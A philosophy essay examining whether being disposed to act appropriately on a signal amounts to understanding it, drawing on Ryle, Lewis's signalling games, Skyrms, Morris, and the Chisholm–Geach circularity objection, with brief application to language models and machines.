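# Does Responding Appropriately to Reasons Show That an Agent Understands?

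## The question and the distinctions it depends on

According to the behavioural criterion, a proposal in the philosophy of mind and language, an agent understands a signal if and only if the agent is disposed to act appropriately on the signal unless it has overriding reasons not to. A signal is anything that an agent produces or uses to convey information or direct action, such as a flag, an alarm call, an order or a sentence. Opponents hold that understanding also requires an inner grasp of some kind, though they disagree about whether that is an experience, a piece of knowledge or an internal model. The dispute is decades old, but language models have given it practical importance. These are neural networks that learn to predict text, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions and act as agents. They often respond correctly without any evident inner grasp.

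### Four swimmers and a flag

Four people have come to swim at a beach where a red flag is flying, which means that swimming is dangerous. The cautious swimmer sees the flag and stays out because of it. The rescuer sees it and goes in anyway, because a child is in trouble. The cold swimmer stays out, but only because the water is cold. The tourist takes the flag for decoration and goes in.

Presumably the cautious swimmer and the rescuer understand the flag, and the tourist does not. The cold swimmer may or may not understand it, since the story leaves open whether he knows the flag code. An onlooker who knew only who went into the water would sort them differently, grouping the cautious swimmer with the cold one and the rescuer with the tourist.

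The onlooker could learn more by watching for longer, to see whether, when the red flag is up, the cold swimmer goes in on a hot day and the rescuer stays out if nobody is drowning. There are hints even on the day itself, since the rescuer may grab a float and shout to the lifeguard first, while the tourist wades in with a snorkel. The onlooker wants to know what each person would do if things were a little different, and under the behavioural criterion, understanding depends on exactly that. By this criterion, the rescuer understands the flag if she would have stayed out had the child not been drowning, and the cold swimmer understands it if he would have stayed out in warm water too.

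The tourist may know what red flags on beaches mean but fail to recognize that this piece of red cloth is one of them. In that case, he understands the kind of signal without recognizing this instance of it.

None of the four needs to know why the water is dangerous. The cause could be a rip current or jellyfish, and the cautious swimmer can understand the flag completely without knowing which. An oceanographer on holiday might be able to explain the current in detail but not know what the flag means. Understanding a signal is therefore different from understanding why something is so, and the behavioural criterion concerns the first.

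Much of the philosophical literature on understanding concerns the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* places linguistic understanding outside mainstream epistemology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) only occasionally discusses what it takes to understand a language or a concept. Applying arguments from that literature to signals therefore requires care. For example, a person who understands why a bridge fell must plausibly know the cause, but understanding a flag has no obvious counterpart to that requirement.

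### Dispositions

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions. The stock example is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) explained that the brittleness of glass consists in the fact that it would fly into fragments if something struck or strained it, not in its breaking at some moment. Similarly, a person can understand what a tsunami siren means without ever hearing one.

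David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, judged the obvious conditional analysis of dispositions simple but false, and credited C. B. Martin with the refutation. The analysis says that a thing is disposed at a given time to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give the response were it to undergo the stimulus at that time. The difficulty is that dispositions come and go, and the stimulus itself might remove one. A glass could in principle lose its fragility at the moment it is struck.

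Another problem is that nobody can list all the conditions and responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions gives the example of a house of cards, which is fragile but collapses where a glass would shatter. It is also unclear whether twisting and shaking count, along with striking, as conditions that trigger fragility. Neither problem is a reason to doubt that wine glasses are fragile, and the rough conditional is good enough for most purposes.

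Understanding is tied even more loosely to any particular behavior. Ryle separated "single-track" dispositions, such as a smoking habit, from those that show themselves in indefinitely many ways. One of his examples of the second kind was the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, which Jane Austen could convey only by showing her in many different situations. Someone who understands the red flag also shows it in many ways. She stays out of the water, calls her children back, warns the tourist, and wonders what is going on when she sees the lifeguards swimming for fun. What she says about the flag is also evidence of whether she understands it, but the rest of her behavior can outweigh it. Ryle's skater insists that the ice will hold, but he shows his doubts by keeping to the edge of the pond and calling his children away from the middle.

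Philosophers have long linked belief to dispositions to behave, and the behavioural criterion extends this idea from beliefs to signals. In *Dispositions*, Mumford (1998) gives belief as an example of a mental state with dispositional implications, in that to believe something is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a fuller version from 1990, on which a person believes something if and only if, given her desires, needs and external circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were true.

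### What the disposition is supposed to show

Suppose the onlooker has watched the cautious swimmer all summer and is satisfied that she has the whole pattern of dispositions. On the constitutive reading of the criterion, understanding the flag consists in having these dispositions, so there is nothing further to find out. On the evidential reading, the dispositions are good but fallible evidence that she understands, roughly as a rash is evidence of measles.

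A single convincing case of an agent with the full disposition but no understanding would refute the constitutive reading, as would a case of understanding without the disposition. The evidential reading is compatible with any number of such cases, provided they are rare among the agents people actually meet. A class of agents that regularly had one without the other would undermine it.

It is easy to move from the weaker reading to the stronger one. *Behaviorism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the step from "behaviour warrants attributing a belief" to "believing consists in behaviour" as short and in some ways appealing, because people learn words like "believe" and "desire" in close connection with what believers and desirers tend to do. This seems to explain the step's appeal, but it is a weak argument for taking it, because people can learn a word from mere signs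 of the thing it names. Most people learn the word "measles" from the spots, although measles is an infection.

Even on the constitutive reading, the onlooker has only evidence that the swimmer understands, and he can be wrong. He sees a finite amount of behaviour on particular days and infers from it a disposition, which covers what the swimmer would do on other days. The constitutive reading removes only the second inference, from the disposition to the understanding.

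*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, describes two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first looks up its answers in a stored list of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The second calculates them from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. An imaginary scientist, Dr Benchmark, holds that performance at least partly constitutes understanding, so the first program understands falling objects better. Another, Dr Decode, holds that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers the second program because of its internal workings. The two scientists agree on all the facts about the programs, and further testing of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement.

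The choice of reading matters for artificial systems. *AI Wellbeing* discusses simulated characters that run on a language model. One of them starts with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and then behaves in ways that tend to bring the party about. If having a desire consists in being disposed to act in the right ways, then such a system can have desires, and we only need to check whether its dispositions are extensive enough. On the evidential reading, we must also ask whether behaviour that is reliable evidence of desire in people is reliable evidence of it in software.

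### Four families of view

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. They sort accounts of it into two core families and identify two further requirements that a philosopher can add to either.

On ability-based accounts, a system's performance constitutes its understanding, whatever produces the performance. Philosophers pick out different abilities, such as making predictions or answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The main difficulty is inferring a general ability from observed performance. A good score on a test is also weaker evidence of ability once developers have optimised the system for that test.

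On model-based accounts, understanding something consists in having an internal model of it. The cautious swimmer understands the flag because something in her represents the connection between red flags and dangerous water. This explains why two systems that give the same answers might differ in understanding. But having a model doesn't seem to be enough if the agent can't use it well. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain turns out to encode Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and they suggest that people would be reluctant to say he understands the law. Some accounts respond by requiring both a model and an ability to use it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), for instance, requires that the agent can use its model to derive, at least approximately, properties of the target.

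The first additional requirement is the right history. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never met a second Alex, who is similar in all relevant respects, but conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If the system seems to understand the first Alex and not the second, the difference can lie only in its history. In the beach example, a visitor might have a private superstition about red cloth and keep out of the sea whenever he sees any. He behaves well enough around the flag, but his habit has no connection with the lifeguards' code.

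The other requirement is experience. In the review's example, a mother denies that her 13-year-old daughter knows what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, not that she misunderstands the word. The requirement's plausibility seems to depend heavily on what is being understood. It is somewhat plausible for love or grief, but much less so for a red flag, which a person who has never been in rough water can apparently understand as well as anyone.

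The behavioural criterion belongs with the ability-based accounts because it sets no conditions on the agent's internal workings, history or subjective experience. It differs from most of them in requiring a disposition, which concerns what an agent would do, rather than an ability, which concerns what it can do. Someone who can heed red flags but never bothers to has the ability without the disposition, yet it would be odd to conclude straight away that he does not understand them. Whether he can meet the criterion depends on what counts as an overriding reason.

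### Ryle and logical behaviourism

Chen and colleagues name three precedents for ability-based accounts: Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, behaviourism, and Turing's test for machine intelligence. Ryle's book is probably the closest ancestor of the behavioural criterion. In it, Ryle argued against a view he traced to Descartes, that the mind is a private place where hidden acts cause public ones. On that view, we understand a chess player's move by inferring an unseen mental operation from it, much as we might infer a lever in the signal-box from the movement of a railway signal.

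Ryle replied that people can visit signal-boxes but not other people's minds, so nobody could ever have established which hidden operations go with which moves. If understanding others depended on inferring those operations, no one would ever have understood anything that anyone else said or did. Ryle thought this conclusion plainly absurd, since chess players follow each other's games all the time. Generalising from one's own case does not help, because it is like drawing conclusions about every signal-box in the country after examining one.

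This is a good argument against hidden acts that nobody could check. It is less effective against current model-based accounts, because researchers can inspect the internal states of a neural network and, to some extent, those of a brain. Chen and colleagues point out that the methods are limited and sometimes unreliable, but this is a practical problem rather than the objection in principle that Ryle raised.

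Ryle explained understanding in terms of competence instead of hidden acts. Understanding, he wrote, "is a part of knowing how". A spectator who follows a chess game draws on the same kind of skill as the players, while one who cannot play may see every move without following the game. To find out whether a soldier's bull's-eye was luck or marksmanship, we look at his other shots and at what happens when the wind strengthens or the target moves. We consider more than the single performance, but we don't look for a secret cause behind it. Ryle also held the constitutive reading, writing bluntly that intelligent performances are "not clues to the workings of minds; they are those workings".

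Logical behaviourism was a stricter doctrine rooted in logical positivism, which tied the meaning of a statement to the observations that would verify it. In a 1935 paper, Carl Hempel held that every meaningful psychological statement can be translated into statements about physical behaviour. The translations ran into trouble because mental words kept appearing in them. The behavioural criterion keeps the word "reasons" and attempts no such translation, so the failure of Hempel's programme does not by itself count against it. Philosophers dispute whether Ryle was a behaviourist at all. According to a blog post, *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), the Ryle scholar Julia Tanney denies that he was one of any sort, while the philosopher Jason Stanley defends reading him as one.

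One objection to both Ryle and Hempel concerns causes, and Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers it the most telling. People ordinarily suppose that Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous. But if his jealousy is just his tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the pattern, because nothing causes itself. The cautious swimmer raises the same difficulty, since we want to say that she heeds red flags because she understands them.

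Ryle's partial answer was that we can explain why a glass broke when a stone hit it by saying it was brittle, even though brittleness is not a further event alongside the impact. We learn that the glass was the kind of thing that breaks easily. Explaining what the swimmer does by saying she understands could be informative in the same way. But brittle glass also has a structure that makes it brittle, and a defender of inner grasp can reply that whatever corresponds to that structure in the swimmer is a better candidate for her understanding than the disposition it produces.

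## Stating the criterion: signals, responses and dispositions

A foreman on a building site shouts "Stop the crane!" As the example of the swimmers showed, the criterion can't simply require the crane operator to do what the order says. An operator who understands the order perfectly well may keep the crane moving for a few seconds to swing its load clear of a crowded pavement. Another operator, who speaks no English, may stop without understanding the order because the shout happens to come just as he breaks for lunch.

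Asking what the operator is disposed to do handles the lunch case, since that operator would have carried on lifting if the foreman had shouted at ten o'clock. But it doesn't handle disobedience. An operator who has quarrelled with the foreman and resolved to ignore him all week is not disposed to stop when he shouts. He still understands the order, since he could hardly defy it on purpose otherwise.

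The "unless" clause is there for people like him. An overriding reason is a consideration that outweighs, for the agent, the reason the signal gives. The pedestrians supply one, and so does the grudge, because the clause concerns what weighs with the operator and not what ought to. The criterion then asks what he would do with an empty pavement and no quarrel. If he would stop, he understands. (Whether anyone can apply this clause without assuming in advance that he understands is a serious worry.)

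The criterion also requires the agent to act on the signal, so he must respond to it differently from how he responds to other signals. A nervous trainee who freezes whenever anyone shouts at him is disposed to stop at "Stop the crane!", but he would also stop at "Lower it!" and "Tea's ready!", so his stopping has little to do with this order in particular.

A response is appropriate if it is what the signal's content calls for, given the agent's aims and situation. We easily take the content of an English sentence for granted, but it is harder to explain how a noise or a light came to call for one response rather than another.

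### How a lantern comes to call for a response

The philosopher David Lewis offered an answer in his 1969 book *Convention*, using a simple game. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, present it through one of Lewis's examples, the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea, but he can only hang lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere can organise the defence, but he sees only the lanterns. The two men want the same outcome.

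Suppose that both score 1 if the defence matches the route and 0 if it does not, and that the two routes are equally likely. The sexton has four possible rules for hanging lanterns, and Revere has four for responding to them. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, sets out the average payoff for each of the sixteen pairs. With lanterns in place of his symbols, they are:

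| Sexton's rule | Revere: one = land, two = sea | Revere: one = sea, two = land | Revere: always defend land | Revere: always defend sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two if by land, one if by sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one lantern | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two lanterns | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The success rates of one half come from guessing. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, Revere does the same thing every night, whatever his rule, and is right half the time.

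Two of the pairs score 1, and Lewis called these signalling systems. In each of them, either man would lower the score by changing his rule alone. If Revere is following the famous code and the sexton abandons it, the score drops from 1 to ½ or 0. Game theorists call such a pair a strict Nash equilibrium. The four pairs at the bottom right, where the sexton ignores the route and Revere ignores the lanterns, are equilibria only in the weaker sense that neither man can raise the score by changing alone, though they could raise it by changing together. The other ten pairs are not stable, because at least one of the men could raise the score by himself.

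A land defence is the appropriate response to one lantern only because the sexton and Revere have settled into one of the two signalling systems. In the other system, the appropriate response to one lantern is a sea defence, and that system works just as well. So whether a response is appropriate depends on more than the receiver. A newcomer to Boston who has the code backwards has dispositions as orderly as Revere's, and he would count as understanding perfectly in a town with the opposite code, but his dispositions don't match those of the people hanging the lanterns in Boston. This partly explains what makes a response correct, although Saul Kripke doubted that facts about dispositions could ever settle which responses are correct.

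Lewis assumed that both players were rational and knew a good deal about each other. In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) shows that signalling systems can arise without either assumption. He first replaces reasoning with evolution. In his model, the share p(A) of a population that follows strategy A changes at the rate p(A) × [U(A) − U], where U(A) is the average payoff to A and U is the average payoff in the population, so strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. In the simplest game, with two equally likely states, almost every starting population evolves to one of the two signalling systems.

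He then replaces evolution with a crude kind of learning. Suppose the sexton has an urn for each route, containing one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns", and Revere has an urn for each signal, containing one ball marked "land" and one marked "sea". Each man draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what is marked on it and puts it back. If the defence succeeds, both add another ball of the kind they drew. Suppose that on the first night the army comes by land, the sexton happens to draw "two lanterns" and Revere draws "land". The next time the army comes by land, the chance of two lanterns will be two in three, up from one in two, and Revere will be more likely to read them as land. Chance successes like this move the pair towards one code. Skyrms reports a proof that in this game the process reaches a signalling system with probability one.

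The result is not fully general, because evolving populations often end up ignoring the signals when one state is much more common than the other. If nine armies in ten come by land, a town that always defends the land route is right 90% of the time, so a code can add little. Anyone who relies on the lanterns will also do badly if their neighbours hang them without checking which way the army is coming. Still, the simplest case shows that signals can come to call for particular responses without anyone working out what they mean.

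### Information or function

Philosophers disagree about what fixes a signal's content in these games. Skyrms says it is information, the change a signal makes to the probabilities of the possible states. He measures this change for each state by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its probability given the signal to its probability beforehand. In the Boston code, one lantern raises the probability of a land attack from ½ to 1, which gives a value of 1, and lowers that of a sea attack from ½ to 0, which gives minus infinity. When a signal rules out some states, as here, Skyrms says its content can be put into words as the claim that one of the remaining states obtains.

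But content of this sort can never be false, as Birch proves in *Propositional content in signalling systems*. A signal's content excludes a state only if senders never produce the signal in that state. For the content to be false, they must have produced the signal in a state it excludes, which is impossible. Birch's example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for different predators and occasionally gives its leopard call on seeing a cheetah. We would like to say that the monkey has raised a false alarm about a leopard, but on the informational view the call has the content "leopard or cheetah", which is true. Likewise, on this view, a sexton who once hung two lanterns by mistake would have changed what two lanterns mean rather than misinforming Revere.

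This matters for the behavioural criterion because people who understand a false signal often act on it, and act appropriately. If Revere sends his men to the shore on the night of the sexton's mistake, he has understood a signal that was wrong. We can describe the case that way only if the signal has the same content when the sexton sends it by mistake as when he sends it correctly.

Birch's repair is to define a signal's content as the information it would carry in an idealised situation. That situation is the equilibrium, nearest to how the population actually behaves, at which senders always use a different signal for each state of the world. A signal can then be false, because senders can actually produce it in a state in which they would not produce it at that equilibrium. Birch admits that "nearest" is sometimes ambiguous, and that outside simple models it can be hard to say what the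 relevant states are.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, look instead at what keeps a signal in use. On their account, a signal's functional content is the state or states in which acting on it pays off well enough to stabilise the behaviour of both sender and receiver. In their example of a mating display, females gain from mating with high-quality males and lose from mating with low-quality ones, while males always prefer to mate. High-quality males always give a costly display, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half of the males that display. With the payoffs they choose, a displaying male is as likely to be of low quality as of high. The display therefore rules out neither, and in Skyrms's terms it has no content that could be put into words. But both sides do better than they would without signals only when the male is of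 high quality. The display's functional content is therefore that the male is of high quality, which is false whenever a low-quality male displays.

Birch objects to treating every false signal as a malfunction, which might seem a simpler way to get the same result. He argues that the low-quality male, or any other successful deceiver, may be working exactly as evolution shaped it to work.

For this criterion, function seems a better source of content than information alone, because it connects a signal to what a receiver should do about it. If the sexton follows the code "one if by land, two if by sea" and Revere reads it backwards, the lanterns carry complete information about the route, yet Revere defends the wrong place every time. Shea and Skyrms both find the information intact in this case, but only the functional account explains why Revere's response is inappropriate.

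One difficulty is that the criterion judges receivers by whether they respond as the functional content requires, but that content depends partly on how receivers respond. This is harmless when we judge one person against an established practice, as with the newcomer to Boston. But if a whole population's stable responses help to determine what its signals mean, it is less clear what it would mean for that population to misunderstand them.

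### Signals that call for no act

So far every signal has had a response that goes with it. But most people who hear and understand the sentence "It rained in Rome in 1820" do nothing. They have no reason to act, so there is nothing for another reason to override.

A delay between signal and response poses little problem for the criterion. In *Signs, Language and Behavior* (1946), the American philosopher Charles Morris based a theory of signs on dispositions. He discussed a driver who hears of a landslide further along the road. The driver may do nothing different for miles, but he is now disposed to avoid that stretch. Morris called this disposition the sign's "interpretant". In his first account, a thing is a sign if it controls behaviour towards a goal much as something else would if the organism observed it. The warning fits this account because it affects the driver's behaviour roughly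 as seeing the landslide would.

Morris (1948), in *Signs About Signs About Signs*, a reply to his critics, defended a second, more technical version, which requires only that the sign cause a disposition to respond under certain conditions. He saw it as an advantage that the organism need not respond at all when the sign occurs. His claim was also weaker than the behavioural criterion because it gave only sufficient conditions for being a sign. Morris, in *Excerpts from Signs, Language and Behavior*, credits the logician Alfred Tarski with suggesting this restriction, so as not to rule out cases that later research might turn up. The "only if" half of the behavioural criterion takes that risk, which looks greatest for sentences about Roman weather.

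Morris himself conceded to the philosopher Max Black that the second version left the relation between signs and goals unclear, since a word such as "black" need not signify anything that an organism is trying to get. Phillips (1950), in *The Concept “Disposition to Respond” in a Behavioral Semiotic*, made the related objection that we can learn nothing from Morris's test about signs in situations that produce no overt behaviour. This seems too strong as a complaint about evidence, because we can judge that an unbroken glass is fragile from what happened to others like it. Similarly, we can judge that someone understands the sentence about Rome partly from how she handles "rained" and "1820" elsewhere. But we still have to say what she is disposed to do with this sentence.

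One reply is to count inferences and later uses as responses. A historian who believes the sentence would distrust a diary that said no rain fell in Rome in 1820. She would answer "yes" if a colleague asked about it, and would turn down a bet that the city stayed dry. The game already allows such responses, because Skyrms lets the receiver's act be drawing a conclusion. Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), similarly treats asserting something to a machine as storing information for future use. He suggests that, for a given user, a symbol means that something is the case if in certain contexts it causes the user to do certain things only when that is the case.

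This reply makes the criterion much less behavioural, because drawing a conclusion can be wholly private. A philosopher who thinks that understanding consists in having an internal model will agree that people who understand draw the right conclusions. A strict defender could count only the outward effects, but those vary greatly with a person's other beliefs and desires, so two people who understand the sentence equally well may share few particular responses to it. Huttegger similarly observes that statements in general guide action only in combination with other statements.

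The other reply is to restrict the criterion to directives and warnings. Lewis provides some basis for this by distinguishing a "signal-to", which is an instruction to the receiver, from a "signal-that", which is a report of a state that leaves the receiver to decide what to do. Huttegger finds something like the distinction among vervets. They usually run straight up a tree when they hear the leopard call, but when they hear the snake call they stand on two legs and look around, and must then work out what to do. However, he regards the difference as a matter of degree. It does not exist in the basic game, where one lantern is equally a report that the army is coming by land and an order to defend the land route.

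The restriction also fails to keep statements out. The order "If it rained in Rome in 1820, stop the crane" is a directive, so even the restricted criterion applies to it. An operator with the right disposition would stop if he knew that it had rained, carry on if he knew that it hadn't, and look it up or ask if he didn't know. He can't reliably do any of this without understanding the part about Rome. Since almost any statement can go after the "if", a theory of understanding orders has to cover statements as well. Counting inferences and later uses therefore seems the better reply, even though it makes the criterion somewhat less simple.

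### Urns and computers

After enough rounds with the urns, Revere's draws match the lanterns almost every time. Suppose we replace Revere with a device that draws balls from the same urns and does what is marked on them. The device is disposed to act appropriately on each signal, and it has no overriding reasons to do otherwise. Taken literally, the behavioural criterion implies that the device understands the lantern code.

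A defender could accept this and say that a code of two signals doesn't take much understanding. More complicated codes give better grounds for doubt. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) gives an example about a professor's clothes. One sender signals whether the professor is wearing a dress or a suit, another signals whether it is red or blue, and the receiver must pick the right outfit out of four. Standard learners of Skyrms's type can master this. But if such a learner loses the information in one part of the message, it loses the information in the other part too. A person who missed "dress" but caught "red" could still rule out the blue clothes. The learner can't, because it has attached responses only to complete pairs of signals.

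Freeborn's own models fix this with receivers that learn from each part of the message separately. The two kinds of receiver can do equally well on complete messages and still differ in their dispositions, because they would respond differently to half a message. The behavioural criterion can therefore distinguish the two without examining their internal workings, as long as the dispositions it covers include responses to damaged and unfamiliar signals.

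Sloman made the bolder claim that even computers without any AI programs already have some of the capacities that make up human understanding. He wrote that a filing cabinet contains information but understands nothing, whereas a computer does things because of the symbols inside it, whatever people take those symbols to mean. Roughly, an instruction denotes an action for a machine if it makes the machine perform that action. Ordinary computers can obey conditional instructions, doing one thing if a test succeeds and another if it fails. They can also use number symbols to count their own operations, which Sloman thought close to the core of what a young child understands by number words. He saw no point in asking which of these capacities are necessary for "real" understanding, because he thought the ordinary concept too imprecise to settle the question.

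Sloman's account of instructions is too broad. A corrupted file may reliably make a computer crash, but it isn't an instruction to crash. Morris had met the same difficulty with signs, since a drug can change how an animal responds to later events without being a sign of anything. A signal can cause a response that it doesn't call for. The signalling game explains this better than Sloman's definition, because in the game a response becomes part of the code only if it benefits both the sender and the receiver.

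Sloman thought the computers of his time lacked desires and preferences of their own. People have them, so what they understand matters to them, because it may serve or frustrate those desires. A computer that merely executes instructions has none, and neither does the device with the urns. The crane operator stops when he hears the order, but he would not stop if that left the load hanging over a crowd. The device has no reasons of any kind, and it meets the "unless" clause only because it therefore has none against responding. Sloman thought that such a machine could understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but not well enough for anyone to trust it to run a company or mind children.

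## Overriding reasons and the charge of circularity

A lifeguard blows her whistle to call everyone out of the sea. Two swimmers know what the whistle means but stay where they are. One has cramp in both legs, and the other is holding up a tired child. The behavioural criterion ought to count both of them as understanding the whistle. But the swimmer with cramp has no reason to stay in the water and simply can't get out, so an "unless" clause that mentions only reasons doesn't cover his case.

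### Masks, finks and paralysis

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, describe two things that can stop a disposition from showing. Their example is a fire in a grate, which is disposed to burn the house down if it gets too hot. If a heat detector sets off sprinklers that put the fire out, the arrangement is a "fink", because the heat that would trigger the disposition causes it to be removed before it can show. If the detector instead drops steel plates around the fireplace, the plates are a "mask", because the fire is as fierce as before but can't spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dispositions adds "mimics", which make a thing behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears someone strike it.

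All three can happen with signals. A cramp masks the swimmer's disposition to come ashore. When a novice panics at the whistle and forgets everything his instructor taught him, something like a fink has removed his disposition. A toddler who knows nothing about flags mimics the disposition if she stays out of the water under every red flag only because her father grabs her hand whenever he sees one.

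Handfield and Bird's argument suggests that the word "disposed" already allows for some interference, but not all. A glass packed in foam is still fragile. Joon is lactose intolerant, and he remains so when he mixes the enzyme lactase into his milk to prevent discomfort. Jim's body makes lactase naturally, and we say that he isn't lactose intolerant, rather than that he is and his own lactase masks it. Handfield and Bird conclude that if the interfering factor is internal to a thing and relatively permanent, the thing doesn't have the disposition. By this reasoning, a man with lifelong paralysis is not disposed to swim ashore when he hears the whistle, though he may understand it perfectly well.

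The criterion therefore needs a clause for interference as well as one for reasons. We can write both into the conditions of the disposition, much as the philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen do for the packed glass. They say the glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but is not disposed to break when struck. The amended criterion is that an agent understands a signal if and only if it is disposed to act appropriately on the signal when nothing prevents it and it has no overriding reason not to.

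Ignorance must not count as something that prevents the agent from acting. The tourist fails to heed the flag because he doesn't know the flag code. If we set that ignorance aside along with cramp and paralysis, we would have to say that everyone understands everything. Handfield and Bird describe a similar difficulty about arithmetic, which they call the privileging problem. Saul adds 189 and 277 and gets 456 instead of 466, because his poor memory makes him forget to carry. If we insist that he is disposed to answer 466 despite his memory, we must admit that he is also disposed to answer 456. We then need a principled reason for saying that only one of these dispositions shows what he means by "plus".

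We can give a rough answer for the beach example. The swimmer with cramp couldn't swim ashore for any other reason either, so his trouble isn't specific to the whistle. The tourist can stay out of the water whenever he likes, and only his response to the flag is missing. The answer is only rough because a phobia of whistles would affect one signal in particular without being a kind of ignorance.

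The swimmer with the child is different, because she could swim ashore but chooses not to. She stays because she believes the child would go under without her and wants to prevent that. She would stay even if she were mistaken and the child were only playing. The "unless" clause therefore depends on what she believes and wants, which exposes the criterion to the old charge of circularity.

### The objection of Chisholm and Geach

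In 1957 two philosophers, the American Roderick Chisholm and the British Peter Geach, independently published versions of this objection to behaviourist accounts of the mind. Applied to signals, it runs as follows:

1. What an agent does on receiving a signal depends on what else it believes and wants.
2. So no description of behaviour fits everyone who understands the signal unless it makes allowance for those other beliefs and wants.
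3. The "unless" clause makes this allowance, because to have an overriding reason, in the relevant sense, is to believe and want certain things.
4. Beliefs and wants are mental states.
5. An explanation of understanding in terms of behaviour alone cannot mention mental states.
6. So the criterion does not explain understanding in terms of behaviour alone.

Geach (1957), in *Mental Acts, Their Content and their Object*, made the point against Ryle's account of belief. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm doubted more broadly that anyone could describe believing, wanting or expecting in the vocabulary we use for merely physical things. He tested this doubt on expectation, which he considered one of the simplest cases.

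Suppose we say that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station if his body is in a state that meeting her there would "fulfil" and not meeting her would "disrupt". If we try to define these two words through reinforcement and surprise, we have to add conditions that use other mental words. Jones may meet his aunt and take her for someone else, so we have to add that he recognises her. He may think that the railway station is the bus terminal, so we have to add something about where he believes he is. If he isn't looking for her, he may feel nothing whether or not he meets her. Even if he is looking, he may find that he can satisfy "desires which are more compelling", and a condition that rules this out is nearly the same as the "unless" clause.

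Chisholm also objected to the phrase "behave appropriately to", which he thought was mental despite sounding behaviourist. His test was whether a statement leaves open the existence of the thing it seems to be about. James can believe that there are tigers in India whether or not there are any, but he can't shoot a tiger that isn't there. Likewise, a swimmer can behave appropriately to a danger that doesn't exist. Lewis's signalling game provides at least a partial answer, because payoffs and a stable code determine which defence is appropriate to the lanterns, and we can describe both without saying what anyone believes. The basic game doesn't give us a similar way to describe overriding reasons, since both players always want the same thing.

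The conclusion seems to me to follow from the premises, and premise 1 is hard to deny, but how much the argument damages the criterion depends on what the criterion is for. The argument defeats a programme like Hempel's, which aimed to translate all talk of the mind into talk of behaviour. Someone who only wants to know how understanding a signal is related to believing and wanting can accept the conclusion and keep the criterion.

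A narrower circle would be more worrying. The crane operator who has quarrelled with the foreman ignores "Stop the crane!" because it is the foreman's order to stop. If we can't describe his reason without saying that he understands the order, the criterion uses understanding to explain understanding. But we can describe his reason as a wish to thwart the foreman, which we can discover by watching how he treats the foreman in general. If he stops when the site manager shouts the same order, we have evidence of the disposition without having assumed that he understood.

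### The prisoner who never lets on

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) argued that mental states need not show in behaviour at all. He imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. They still report their pains, in pleasant voices. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who don't report their pains and pretend not to know what pain is. Their children are born with the same ideals, so even the infants never cry out.

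If this story is coherent, then nothing about someone's behaviour follows from their being in pain, not even a claim hedged with "normally" or "probably". Putnam compared pain to a disease. Doctors used to recognise polio by its symptoms, but when they found the virus that causes it, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The disease was the cause of the symptoms, and a cause is not made up of its effects.

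We can construct a similar example about understanding. A prisoner of war knows his guards' language and has resolved never to let them find out. When a guard warns him that the soup is hot, he eats it anyway and burns his mouth. When the guards order him to move left, he looks blank until someone pushes him. Over the years, secrecy becomes a point of honour, and even after his release he keeps the secret until he dies. Surely he understood the guards all along.

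The prisoner doesn't refute the criterion as easily as the super-super-spartans refute logical behaviourism, because he always has an overriding reason not to respond. Putnam imagined converting one super-spartan, who then begins to show pain in the normal way and reports that it is no worse than before. Similarly, if the prisoner gave up his resolution, he would presumably start responding to the guards immediately. A prisoner who had never learnt the language would need months of lessons first. This difference is real even if the first prisoner never gives up his resolution and the second never takes lessons.

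The case becomes harder if the prisoner's resolution is permanent and as much a part of him as Jim's lactase is of Jim. By Handfield and Bird's reasoning, he would then not be disposed to respond to the guards. A defender of the criterion can answer that it requires only that he be disposed to respond when he has no overriding reason not to, and he still is. But Jim is also disposed to suffer from milk when his lactase is missing, and we don't call him lactose intolerant. So the defender has to explain why we should set aside a lifelong loyalty but not a lifelong enzyme. The best explanation is probably that we want to know whether the prisoner understands, separately from what he cares about, whereas "lactose intolerant" describes how the whole body copes with milk. That is reasonable, but the disposition then has little connection to anything the prisoner will ever do.

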